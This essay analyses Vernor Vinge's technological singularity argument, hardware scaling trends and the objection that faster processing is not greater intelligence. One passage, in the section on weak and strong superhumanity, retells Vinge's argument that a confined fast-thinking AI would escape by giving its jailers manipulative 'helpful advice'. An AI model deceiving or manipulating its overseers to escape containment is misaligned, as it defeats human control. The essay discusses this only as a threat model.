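# Vernor Vinge's singularity argument and the objection that processing speed is not intelligence

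## What is meant by computing power, processing speed and intelligence

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which an intelligence greater than human begins to drive technical progress, and after which forecasts based on human experience stop working. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, did much to make the idea famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued, largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware, that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. Critics reply that a faster computer does the same things sooner without becoming more intelligent. Vinge had raised part of this objection himself in the same essay.

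Much of the dispute hangs on the words "faster" and "intelligent", and people use each of them for several different things.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

Vinge credited two forerunners. One was John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing, who died in 1957. In the memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. (In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero.) This is thin evidence, because Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, in his own words, and did not date it. He mentioned neither computers nor intelligence, and Vinge noticed that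 von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

The other forerunner, the British statistician I. J. Good, did write about intellect. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. His conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that each machine improves on its designer by enough to keep the series going.

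Good's explosion begins only once somebody has built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it does not depend on how they built it. His one remark about the step before was a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needed to build a machine as intelligent as a person, because people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much would fairly probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no argument for this at that point, and Vinge's critics reject a similar inference, that spending more on a machine produces a better mind.

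### Four quantities behind the word "faster"

A processor works in ticks, and its *clock speed* is the number of ticks per second. One gigahertz is a billion ticks per second. Processing speed is the number of steps the processor takes per second, one after another, while its program stays the same. It equals the clock speed multiplied by the number of steps completed per tick.

Computing power, or *operations per second*, is a broader measure than clock speed because it counts parallel work (steps done at the same time) as well as serial work (steps done one after another). A thousand one-gigahertz processors have the same clock speed as one of them but a thousand times the computing power.

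*Total operations* is computing power multiplied by running time. One processor running for a thousand seconds performs the same number of operations as a thousand such processors running for one second. In machine learning, training compute is the total used to produce a model, and test-time compute is the total the finished model uses to answer a question.

*Software* is the algorithms, learned parameters and organisation that determine what a machine does with its operations. Suppose a program has to find one name in an alphabetical list of a million. Reading down from the top may take a million comparisons. Checking the middle name, discarding the wrong half and repeating takes about twenty. Even on a computer fifty thousand times slower, a program using the second method would take about as long as one using the first in its worst case, and the hardware figures would not show this difference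 between the programs.

### Transistor counts and clock speeds

Moore's law is a claim about how many components manufacturers can fit on a chip, though people often cite it as a law about speed. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points for 1959 to 1964. Each point was the number of components per circuit at which the cost per component was lowest. The line implied a doubling every twelve months and about 65,000 components per chip by 1975. That year Moore, by then at Intel, judged that the industry had kept to his projection, and he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. An Intel Pentium of 1995 held nearly five million transistors, and later chips have held more than a billion.

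For about three decades more transistors did also mean faster ones. A committee of the US National Academies explained why in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), which drew on a 1974 paper by the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues. Suppose that engineers shrink every length on a chip, and the voltage too, by a factor κ, typically about 1.4 from one generation to the next. Then:

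- κ² times as many switching elements (gates) fit on the same area, which is about twice as many;
- each gate switches κ times as fast, so the clock can run about 40% faster;
- each switch takes 1/κ³ of the energy, because the energy is proportional to the capacitance (which falls by κ) times the square of the voltage (which falls by κ²).

The heat from each square millimetre is the number of gates times the rate of switching times the energy per switch:

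κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1

So a new generation could have twice the gates and a faster clock and run no hotter.

This arrangement depended on lowering the voltage, which engineers could not keep doing. Very small transistors leak current, and they need a minimum voltage to switch. If the voltage stays constant, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ, the product above becomes κ², and the heat roughly doubles with every generation. Designers had added to the heat by raising clock speeds faster than smaller gates alone allowed, mainly by splitting the work of each clock tick into smaller steps. Air cooling can remove only about 130 watts per chip. Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years, a total factor of over 600, but this growth slowed sharply in the early 2000s.

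The practical limit on clock speed has been around 4 gigahertz since 2006, according to lecture slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis. Top consumer chips in 2026 still run at single-digit gigahertz, while the number of cores (complete processors on one chip) has gone from one to dozens, according to an unsigned explainer, Why-How's *Why CPU clock speeds stopped climbing*. Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, so today's desktop machines run at less than ten times the rate he predicted for that year.

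Transistor counts kept rising, however. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues observed in *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (2011) that designers had used the extra transistors to add cores since 2005, and warned that heat might soon limit this strategy as well. The National Research Council expected the same, and thought that chips designed for particular kinds of computation were a promising way around the limit. A buyer with enough money and electricity can also connect more chips, which adds computing power even if individual chips don't improve.

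### What the stall means for an argument about speed

When Vinge wrote, transistor counts, clock speeds and computing power were all rising together, so he had little reason to say which of them his argument depended on. The distinction has mattered since about 2005, because clock speeds have barely risen since then while operations per second have grown greatly. This trend helps an argument that needs only more operations per second, but it gives almost no support to the idea of a machine mind that thinks like a person but a million times faster because its clock runs faster.

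Computing power and processing speed are not wholly separate, since parallel hardware can produce speed if the work can be divided. Good estimated that the human cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons, all working at once, and expected computers to have a pulse rate about a million times that of the brain. On these figures, the brain's advantage in parallelism is about five thousand times the computer's advantage in speed. A single processor that handled a billion neurons a second, one at a time, would need five seconds to update every neuron once. A thousand such processors working in parallel could do it in five milliseconds, if passing messages between them took no time. Adding processors would keep speeding up the simulation until each neuron had its own processor, after which only a faster clock would help.

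Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel". He had some doubt because he thought the brain might spend much of its activity guarding against errors by its unreliable neurons. If so, a machine with reliable parts could manage with far fewer operations.

Other work is hard to divide among processors. If a tenth of a program's running time goes on steps that must each wait for the one before, no number of extra processors can make the program run more than ten times as fast. Programmers also have to find the parts that can be divided and write code to run them in parallel, and the 2011 committee warned that parallel hardware would succeed only if they managed this. Software therefore matters even to speed, because since the stall, speeding up even an old task has often meant rewriting the program.

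Parallel hardware can also run many copies of a mind at ordinary speed, which is different from running one copy faster. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considered a simulated society that uses all its new computing power to add members. He reasoned that no individual in it would become faster or more intelligent, though the society as a whole might invent more per year. He also doubted that adding people to a decision reliably improves it, but he gave no data on this.

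### Three uses of "intelligence"

"Intelligence" often means performance on tasks such as playing chess or proving theorems. Time affects this measure only when the task has a deadline. Tournament chess is timed, so a program that examines more positions per second may find better moves, which by this standard makes it more intelligent. The score is the same whether insight or brute calculation produced the moves. Good recognised early that this makes speed hard to separate from thought. He wrote that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy and people in imagination, but that a large part of the imagination in chess reduces to routine, and a machine that worked through the routine might look imaginative even to its programmer. Some tasks also limit how well any system can perform. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a perfect strategy is easy to find and extra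 speed cannot improve on it.

Psychologists usually use "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean the ability that human intelligence tests measure. An IQ score places a person relative to other people. Some tests set time limits or give credit for quick answers, while others let people take as long as they like. Someone whose thoughts ran twice as fast, with no other change, would probably score higher on a timed test but give the same answers on an untimed one, only sooner. It is doubtful how far such scores apply to machines. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. He took this as a sign that tools already amplify intelligence, but it could as easily mean that the tests don't measure much when people take them with a computer's help.

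A definition by Shane Legg and Hutter has no human yardstick in it. For them intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The chess computer Deep Blue does badly by this standard, because it could do nothing except play chess. They also gave the definition a mathematical form, which in outline is a weighted average:

Υ(agent) = Σ w(environment) × V(agent, environment)

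Here V is how well the agent can expect to do in a given environment, and w is the weight of that environment, which is larger for simpler environments. The sum runs over every environment the agent might face, and the result lies between zero and one.

This sum has no term for the time the agent takes to think. By Legg and Hutter's measure, the most intelligent possible agent is AIXI, a mathematical construction that no computer could ever run because it would need infinite computation to make its choices.

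Hutter argued that if an agent and its whole environment speed up together, their interactions stay the same, and nobody could detect the change without an outside clock. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between observations, and its decisions should improve, although there may be a limit to what thinking can extract from the same few observations. On this account, only speed relative to the surroundings matters. That makes it hard to separate speed from intelligence entirely, because in practice the surroundings (other people, markets, an approaching car) keep changing while the agent thinks.

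He also asked whether, if two programs give exactly the same answers to everything, the faster one is more intelligent. They are equal on a measure that ignores time, but the faster one can score higher on a timed test. In a debate on the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser (2012) suggested that a better definition of intelligence might add a penalty for the use of resources. If that penalty covered computing time, the faster program would be more intelligent by definition.

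## Vinge's argument from faster hardware to superhuman intelligence

Vinge first published the idea in January 1983, in a one-page opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* includes a scan of the page. He made the full argument in an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising thinking machines within the next thirty, so Vinge gave a definite window and wrote that he would be surprised if the event fell outside it.

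### The argument step by step

Vinge did not number his steps. Reconstructed from the 1993 text, they run roughly as follows:

1. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades and will go on improving.
2. Within about thirty years, this improvement will let people create greater-than-human intelligence by at least one of four routes: AI, computer networks, human-computer interfaces or biology.
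3. If people can create such an intelligence, somebody will, because every advance in automation gives an advantage over rivals who hold back.
4. An intelligence greater than human will make progress much faster, and this progress will include the creation of still more intelligent successors at ever shorter intervals.
5. Human models of the future cannot cope with a world that such intelligences are changing.
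6. Therefore a runaway will probably begin between 2005 and 2030, and forecasts based on human experience will fail beyond it.

Steps 1 and 2 use the hardware trend directly. Vinge wrote that the first three routes depend "in large part" on better hardware, and he began his thirty-year forecast with "Based largely on this trend". Both phrases allow for other grounds, which he did not specify. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the essay, dropped both qualifications and wrote only "Based on this trend". Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with notes he had written in 2003, added that the biological route also depends indirectly on computer hardware.

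We can use a hardware trend to predict when a machine will reach a given number of operations per second, but not whether anyone will know how to program it. Step 2 therefore needs the further premise that the software (or the interface, or the biology) will be ready at about the same time as the hardware. Vinge did not list this among his assumptions, but he had doubts about it in 1993 and expressed them more strongly in later years.

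The plausibility of steps 3 and 5 does not depend on hardware trends. Step 3 is about competition. Vinge thought that even if every government feared the Singularity, laws against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Step 5 requires only that the successors be more intelligent than people. Step 4 is harder to classify because Vinge described the runaway partly in terms of speed.

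Vinge also made the argument without referring to hardware. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to smarter machines, and that this ends the human era. This version is conditional and has no date. The hardware trend adds the date and some of the confidence that the condition will be met.

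### The four routes

Vinge's first route is a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. He acknowledged that people disputed whether a machine could equal a human being, but thought that if one could, there was little doubt that a better one would soon follow. The second route is a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. In the third, a person and a computer are linked so closely that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. In the fourth, biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

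Vinge called work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and he thought it a much easier route than pure AI because in human beings "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Some of the projects he suggested were modest, such as opening chess tournaments to teams of people and computers, and writing software that would let a group use each member's expertise without egos getting in the way. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

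The objection that a faster computer is no more intelligent applies much less to these projects than to AI, because they start with people who are already intelligent and the computer only has to make them more so. But they have bottlenecks other than processing speed. Vinge estimated that a direct link between brain and computer would be of great use to stroke victims even at 100 bits per second, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. To build that connection, engineers would first need to know the fine structure of the visual system and then place a huge web of electrodes with great precision.

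Vinge gave the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. This reasoning is sound if the routes can fail separately. If each of the four had an independent, even chance of failing, all would fail only one time in sixteen. But by Vinge's account, three of them depend heavily on computer hardware and the fourth depends on it indirectly, so a halt in hardware progress could block most or all of them at once. Having several routes therefore protects the argument well against the failure of one research programme, but rather little against the failure of step 1.

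### Hardware sets the earliest date

Vinge did not think that powerful hardware would be enough. He did think that hardware as powerful as the brain was nearly necessary, and wrote that it was "probably foolish" to expect human-equivalent intelligence before such hardware existed. The one exception he mentioned was that somebody might build a human equivalent out of weaker hardware by giving up speed, producing an artificial being who was literally slow. He thereby conceded that speed and intelligence are separable, since the slow being would have a person's mind but take longer over everything.

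He called that possibility far-fetched because he thought writing the software would more likely be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation". If so, self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become *substantially* more powerful than the brain. He did not explain why, but presumably he meant that experiments use up computing power and that early programs would waste much of it.

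Hardware parity with the brain then marks the earliest likely date for human-equivalent AI, and the actual date is later by however long the software takes. Vinge never estimated this delay. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop put parity ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. His own window for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, nearly matches that range. It would have left twenty years or more for software if parity came early in the workshop's range, and no time if parity came late. His upper limit of 2030 therefore depends on a guess about how long the software would take, which could not be derived from hardware trends.

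### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge drew his best-known distinction while arguing about safety. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement could not work. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

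The arithmetic is simple. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so

31,600,000 seconds ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 32 seconds.

The prisoner lives through a year in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. If the masters leave overnight for eight hours, the prisoner has some nine hundred years to think and plan.

The same factor slows everything the prisoner can learn from outside. To the prisoner, a master who speaks two words a second would seem to say one word about every six days. The prisoner would have to plan the escape almost entirely from knowledge already in the house, then test the plan on people who hardly seem to move. Vinge's conclusion may still hold, since persuading one careless master might be enough. But the prisoner has ample time to reason and very little new evidence, and it is unclear how much a mind in that position could learn about anything other than its jailers.

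Vinge called this kind of superintelligence, a mind equivalent to a human one but faster, *weak superhumanity*. *Strong superhumanity* would require more than speed. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like, but he thought the difference was profound. To illustrate it, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

Vinge also thought that weak superhumanity would not last. The fast thinker would "probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time", and at a million to one, three weeks outside are about 57,000 years inside. He gave no reason at that point, but near the end of the essay he wrote that a mind which stays at the same capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. Three thousand years inside would take about 26 hours of outside time. The figures are loose and don't quite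 agree, but on either one, extra speed soon stops being useful unless the mind can also grow.

Vinge's remarks on strong superhumanity concern organisation and communication more than speed. Strongly superhuman beings would exchange thoughts at rates far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of a self, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Such a being would probably resemble what the AI researcher Marvin Minsky called a "society of mind", a mind made up of many cooperating parts, except that some of the parts would be as capable as a person. Hardware matters because copying and merging need a great deal of bandwidth, but someone or something still has to work out how to join the parts so that the whole thinks better than the parts do.

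### Does the runaway need speed or a better mind?

Vinge remarked that most speculation about superintelligence seemed to assume the weak kind. He thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind, but his description of the runaway relies on speed.

Vinge based the argument on an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works, so that "the world acts as its own simulator". People can simulate possibilities in their heads, and they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that by building machines that run such simulations "at much higher speeds", people were entering a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Read literally, this last step is only a gain in speed, and in the passage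 on confinement he said that such a gain gives only weak superhumanity.

In the earlier step of the analogy, people overtook natural selection by using a different method rather than by doing the same thing faster. Their speed came from imagining outcomes instead of waiting for generations of animals to live and die. To repeat that step, machines would need something that improves on human thought the way human thought improved on natural selection. Faster simulation might be part of it, but Vinge did not describe the rest.

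His text therefore supports two readings of step 4. On the weak reading, machine researchers with human-level minds work very fast and design their successors sooner. Fast hardware could bring this about once a single human-equivalent program existed. The machines might then do centuries of research in a few days, which would make forecasting hopeless in practice, but a person with enough time could still follow each discovery. On the strong reading, the successors think in ways that people cannot follow. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, plainly had this in mind when he compared people trying to imagine events after the Singularity to a flatworm trying to imagine opera. The strong reading fits step 5 much better, but extra speed does not explain how such minds come to exist.

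### The exchange of 1998

Five years after the essay, the economist Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge's claims examined one at a time. He invited 34 people to comment on the singularity concept, and 13 did so (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge answered them, and a two-week open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

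Vinge softened step 5 somewhat. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, reported being mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean that the world after the Singularity would be unknowable, only "qualitatively less understandable". Another participant, Hal Finney, supported a milder claim by pointing out that butterflies have no understanding of people but still do fairly well by treating them as large animals to avoid (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Ants and lice also thrive around people. Human beings might likewise predict some simple things about their successors while missing nearly everything the successors cared about.

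Vinge had said that people were developing devices that could run simulations faster than their own biological "hardware" could, and that the resulting speedup might make progress look vertical. Hanson took this to mean that the rate of progress increases with processor speed. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

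In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Finney replied that Vinge probably did not intend such a simple relationship between speed and progress. The new simulations would be larger and more detailed as well as faster, and there might be a threshold below which computers contribute little. Finney argued that if computing power kept growing, it would exceed all human brainpower within a few decades. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as human ones, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. This reply gives a reason to doubt that progress is strictly proportional to speed, but in the last step Finney assumes that computers will have the necessary software, which is the point in dispute. Hanson answered that, even granting this, computing power would double perhaps every two years, which might be too slow for the runaway that Vinge described.

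Hanson thought that the most coherent argument for explosive growth came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his writing on the dangers of AI. Suppose that researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time is

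2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and by then the number of doublings has become infinite. Hanson objected, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, that past experience did not fit this model. Humanity had tripled since 1930 and the number of people working on computer hardware had grown as well, but the doubling time had not shrunk to match. Nor did he expect that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve it. He had no figures for the research workforce and asked whether anybody else did.

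Yudkowsky replied that he had offered the series as an illustration of feedback, not as a plausible scenario. He called it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, "increases in intelligence rather than mere speed". He also claimed that he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years if he had as much computing power as one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He based this claim on confidence in his own ability, which is very weak support for the software premise, but the claim does show how little of the difficulty he attributed to hardware.

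In his contribution on 16 September, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence appeared plausible if technical progress continued for a while longer, and it would bring forms of progress less understandable than those of the past. Neither claim refers to hardware, speed or a date. Hanson then gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and would not defend his dramatic opinions about how soon or how fast. The complaint is fair. The two claims are easier to defend than the 1993 argument mainly because they omit steps 1 and 4.

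In the same message, Vinge applied his distinction to *uploads*, which are copies of people's brains running as software. He wrote that raising only their clock rate would produce weak superhumanity. The uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", though to the outside world they would be superhuman in a way. He also ranked the possible outcomes, but called it foolish to bet. His first was a very fast takeoff from networks of many small devices. His second was that no Singularity happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

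### How Vinge thought it might fail

Vinge's 1993 essay already gave reasons the Singularity might never come. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued against machine minds, and a minority at the 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed. Without a Singularity, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work needed to improve it. There would be some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up", and the result would be a golden age that was also an end of progress.

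Clock speeds did level off at about that time, but this is poor evidence that Vinge's failure scenario came true. They leveled off because of heat, and the number of transistors per chip kept rising. Vinge's scenario was a general stall that would begin when people could no longer design more complex hardware, even though improvement was still physically possible.

In his 2003 notes, written ten years later, Vinge thought he had missed the best objection to his argument. People might have all the hardware power they needed but still be unable to organise the parts to behave in a superhuman way. Software projects would keep growing, and engineers would be unable to manage them. He called this "the strongest argument against the possibility of the technological Singularity". It is close to the objection critics usually make against Vinge, that a faster computer is not a more intelligent one.

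He put the idea as a half-joking law, which he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. The greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

E = k log H

Here k is a constant, and the effectiveness of hardware covers speed, bandwidth and memory. Doubling E requires squaring H. If hardware doubles every two years, it becomes about a million times better in forty years, but each of the twenty doublings adds the same fixed amount to E. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only linear growth in what software can do. Vinge had no measurements to support the formula and did not claim any, so it is best read as an illustration of one way step 2 could fail.

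He also described how such a failure could slow progress in hardware. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, an address to a computing conference, Vinge (2005) suggested that research in physics and materials science would flounder without good software, and that hardware would level off as a result. In his 2007 talk, he added an economic reason, which was that customers who can't exploit more powerful chips stop asking for them, so manufacturers slow down. He expected simple, regular parts such as data storage to keep improving longest, leaving people with superb audio-visual entertainment and very large databases that nobody could use properly. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wondering what had happened to the Singularity.

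Vinge hoped the software would come from methods that do not require a programmer to design every part. At the USENIX conference he mentioned genetic programming, in which programs vary and compete, and neural nets, networks of simple units that learn from examples. He said people had worked on both for a long time, and the hardware "may be up to the promise" now. Programming might come to resemble evolution, embryology or teaching, and it would waste far more computing power than programmers did in 2005. This is the closest Vinge came to supplying the missing premise in step 2, because it gives a reason why better hardware might help produce better software.

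### Later statements, and the contrast with Kurzweil

Vinge kept his forecast despite these doubts. In his 2003 notes he still found the range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable, and in 2007 he began the talk on failure by reminding listeners that he considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. Vinge (2010) repeated both the judgment and the dates in a talk at an AI conference, and added that hardware still seemed to be on track.

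By then Vinge's list of routes had changed. He no longer listed biology separately, remarking that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs". He added "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. He now called the breadth of projects that might lead to the Singularity one of the strongest arguments for it. That breadth gives less support than it appears to, because Digital Gaia relies on cheap hardware at least as much as AI does.

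He also continued to think that the change could be very sudden. *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), his essay for an engineering magazine, gave two reasons in a passage quoted by Gizmodo. One was the rise of humans, who could bring about change orders of magnitude faster than other animals. The other was the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet. The worm is good evidence that a finished program can spread quickly, but it did not become more intelligent as it spread. The rise of humans is closer to the evidence he needed, but it is a single case and took far longer than a few hours.

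One of the clearest differences between Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is the other well-known statement of the idea, is how sudden they expected the transition to be. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. A "hard takeoff" takes perhaps less than a hundred hours and gives no obvious warning. Vinge was quite hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he considered plausible, even likely.

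Vinge and Kurzweil also differ about the date. According to an archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, Kurzweil expected the Singularity around 2045, with superhuman AI appearing at about the time the computing power of all computers exceeds that of all human brains. Vinge's threshold was much lower, hardware substantially more powerful than a single brain, which may explain part of the difference.

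By the same account, Kurzweil also relied on a longer trend, tracing exponential growth back from integrated circuits through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to electromechanical computers, and he expected it to continue. In 1993 Vinge had used only the last few decades of hardware, and at the USENIX conference he told his audience not to accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated". He preferred to prepare for several scenarios, with separate ones for a collapse of hardware, a levelling off and continued growth. This is odd advice from someone who had based a forecast largely on a trend, but it fits his idea of a singularity as a place where some regularity breaks down. The hardware curve might help predict when that breakdown would come, but not what would follow it.

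## The objection that faster processing is not greater intelligence

A critic can accept all of Vinge's claims about the steady improvement of hardware and still deny that this improvement leads to better minds. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in *IEEE Spectrum* magazine's 2008 special report on the Singularity, writing that sheer processing power is not a "pixie dust" that makes every problem disappear. The AI researcher Toby Walsh quoted the remark with approval in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

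Pinker's objection is thin. His main point was that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely. In his childhood people pictured domed cities and jet-pack commuting, and neither arrived. That is a reason to distrust all vivid forecasts, but it has nothing to do with computers in particular. Vinge did not claim that processing power solves every problem, so the dispute is about which problems it solves.

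The objection is stronger when we separate four claims that critics often conflate. The first is that speed, by definition, is not intelligence. The second is that a mind with the wrong structure stays limited however fast it runs. The third is that machines lack the right software, and the fourth is that ability takes years of experience. A person can hold any of these without the others, and each would damage a different part of Vinge's argument.

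### Speed with nothing else changed

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumed that speed and intelligence are independent concepts, so a system that gets faster, with no other relevant change, does not become more intelligent. He gave no argument for this. He adopted it as a definition so that he could examine Good's intelligence explosion separately from the speed explosion, in which fast machine designers build still faster machines.

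Vinge counted weak superhumanity (a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster) as a form of superintelligence. Chalmers used the label AI+ for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. A program equal to an average person but running a million times faster would not qualify. If Chalmers's usage is right, building such a program would not create greater-than-human intelligence, so it would not fulfil step 2 of Vinge's argument. Under that usage, the weak reading of step 4, in which fast human-level researchers drive the runaway, would not describe an explosion of intelligence either.

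The prisoner in Vinge's example, who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, would escape just as easily whether or not we count speed as intelligence, because the definition doesn't change what a fast mind could do. The conceptual claim that speed is not intelligence therefore refutes anyone who unknowingly treats "faster" as "more intelligent", but it doesn't answer the direct argument that enough speed would transform the world.

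Chalmers's stipulation is in tension with another in the same paper. To avoid disputes about consciousness, he proposed measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or would produce. But when time is limited, a faster system produces different outputs. It may catch a ball that a slower system would miss, or finish an exam that a slower one would not. He could reply that we should discount these differences because they come from speed, but then we need a way to tell which differences in behaviour to discount. Hutter's thought experiments show why this is difficult.

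### Who would notice the change

Hutter imagined an *agent* (anything that observes and acts) in an *environment* (everything the agent interacts with). He asked what happens when extra computing power speeds up both, only the environment, or only the agent.

If a simulated world and its inhabitants speed up at the same rate, as they would if somebody ran the simulation on a faster computer, the inhabitants notice nothing. Hutter added that if they could see the real world, it would appear to slow down, and the people in it would look slower "but not dumber". The people outside would see the simulated society speed up. For a while they could record it and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further behind until their equipment could no longer keep up. They would have seen the society become much faster but perhaps no more intelligent.

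Speeding up only the environment has the same effect on an agent as slowing the agent down. Hutter's example is a person held back by colleagues who are slow to respond. When they answer sooner, that person gets more done and can base each decision on more information. So an agent's decisions can improve even though its own processing has not changed. The agent still needs enough computing power to process what it receives, and Hutter expected a limit to how much information it could usefully search through.

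If only the agent speeds up, everyone around it should see it make better decisions, while to the agent its surroundings would seem to slow down and provide very little new information.

Extra time to think helps more with some tasks than others. A chess player who thinks ten times faster under the usual clock effectively has ten times as long for every move, and the board already shows all the relevant information. A doctor who thinks ten times faster still has to wait three days for the laboratory to return a blood test. The same increase in speed could make the chess player much stronger without changing the doctor's diagnosis.

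Hutter concluded that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion, because in some of his cases nobody would perceive any increase in intelligence. This supports the critics, but he also conceded that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence". One reason is that many AI programs use *anytime algorithms*, which can give an answer whenever someone stops them and a better one if they run for longer. On a faster machine, such a program makes better decisions by the same deadline. In simple, well-defined settings, mostly search and planning, some programs reach the best possible answer if they have unlimited computing power. In more realistic settings, which usually involve learning, they improve for a while and then get stuck below the best answer, so extra speed stops improving their decisions.

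This concession weakens another argument Hutter sketched. If progress in AI has come mainly from better hardware, if speed has nothing to do with intelligence, and if humans are truly intelligent, then machines with general human-level intelligence might still be far away, because decades of progress would not have made machines any more intelligent. Hutter remarked that these were "a lot of ifs". The second is the weakest, since his own cases show that speed and intelligence are often linked.

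Slow-motion recordings of a superhuman society could also test Vinge's distinction. Hutter considered the possibility that intelligence has an upper bound, as it does in games with a perfect strategy, and that humans are not far below it. He thought this unlikely, but if it were true, people could understand the society by playing the recording slowly enough, and its members would be superhuman only in Vinge's weak sense. If people could not follow the recording at any speed, the superhuman minds would differ from human minds in kind, not only in speed.

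### The fast-thinking dog

Vinge used the example of a sped-up dog to explain strong superhumanity, which a sped-up human mind might fall as far short of as the dog falls short of a human. Walsh turned the example into an objection. Believers in the singularity, he wrote, argue that silicon has a large speed advantage over the brain and that Moore's law doubles this advantage every two years or so. He answered that speed alone does not bring intelligence, and that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. The believers' argument was already weak by 2016, because clock speeds had stalled about ten years earlier.

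The objection rests on a claim about the brain's structure. A dog's brain is organised in a way that suits it to some tasks and not others, and speeding it up doesn't change that organisation. Hutter made the same observation without the thought experiment. He wrote that people are more intelligent than dogs but not faster, and that dogs are more than just faster than worms, even if nobody can say exactly where the difference lies. He stated this as fact and cited no measurements of speed.

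If the structural claim is true, it rules out any version of step 2 in which existing programs become as intelligent as humans merely by running on faster computers. It also rules out one route to the strong reading of step 4, because machines with human-level minds could not make themselves strongly superhuman merely by building faster processors to run on and would have to change how they think.

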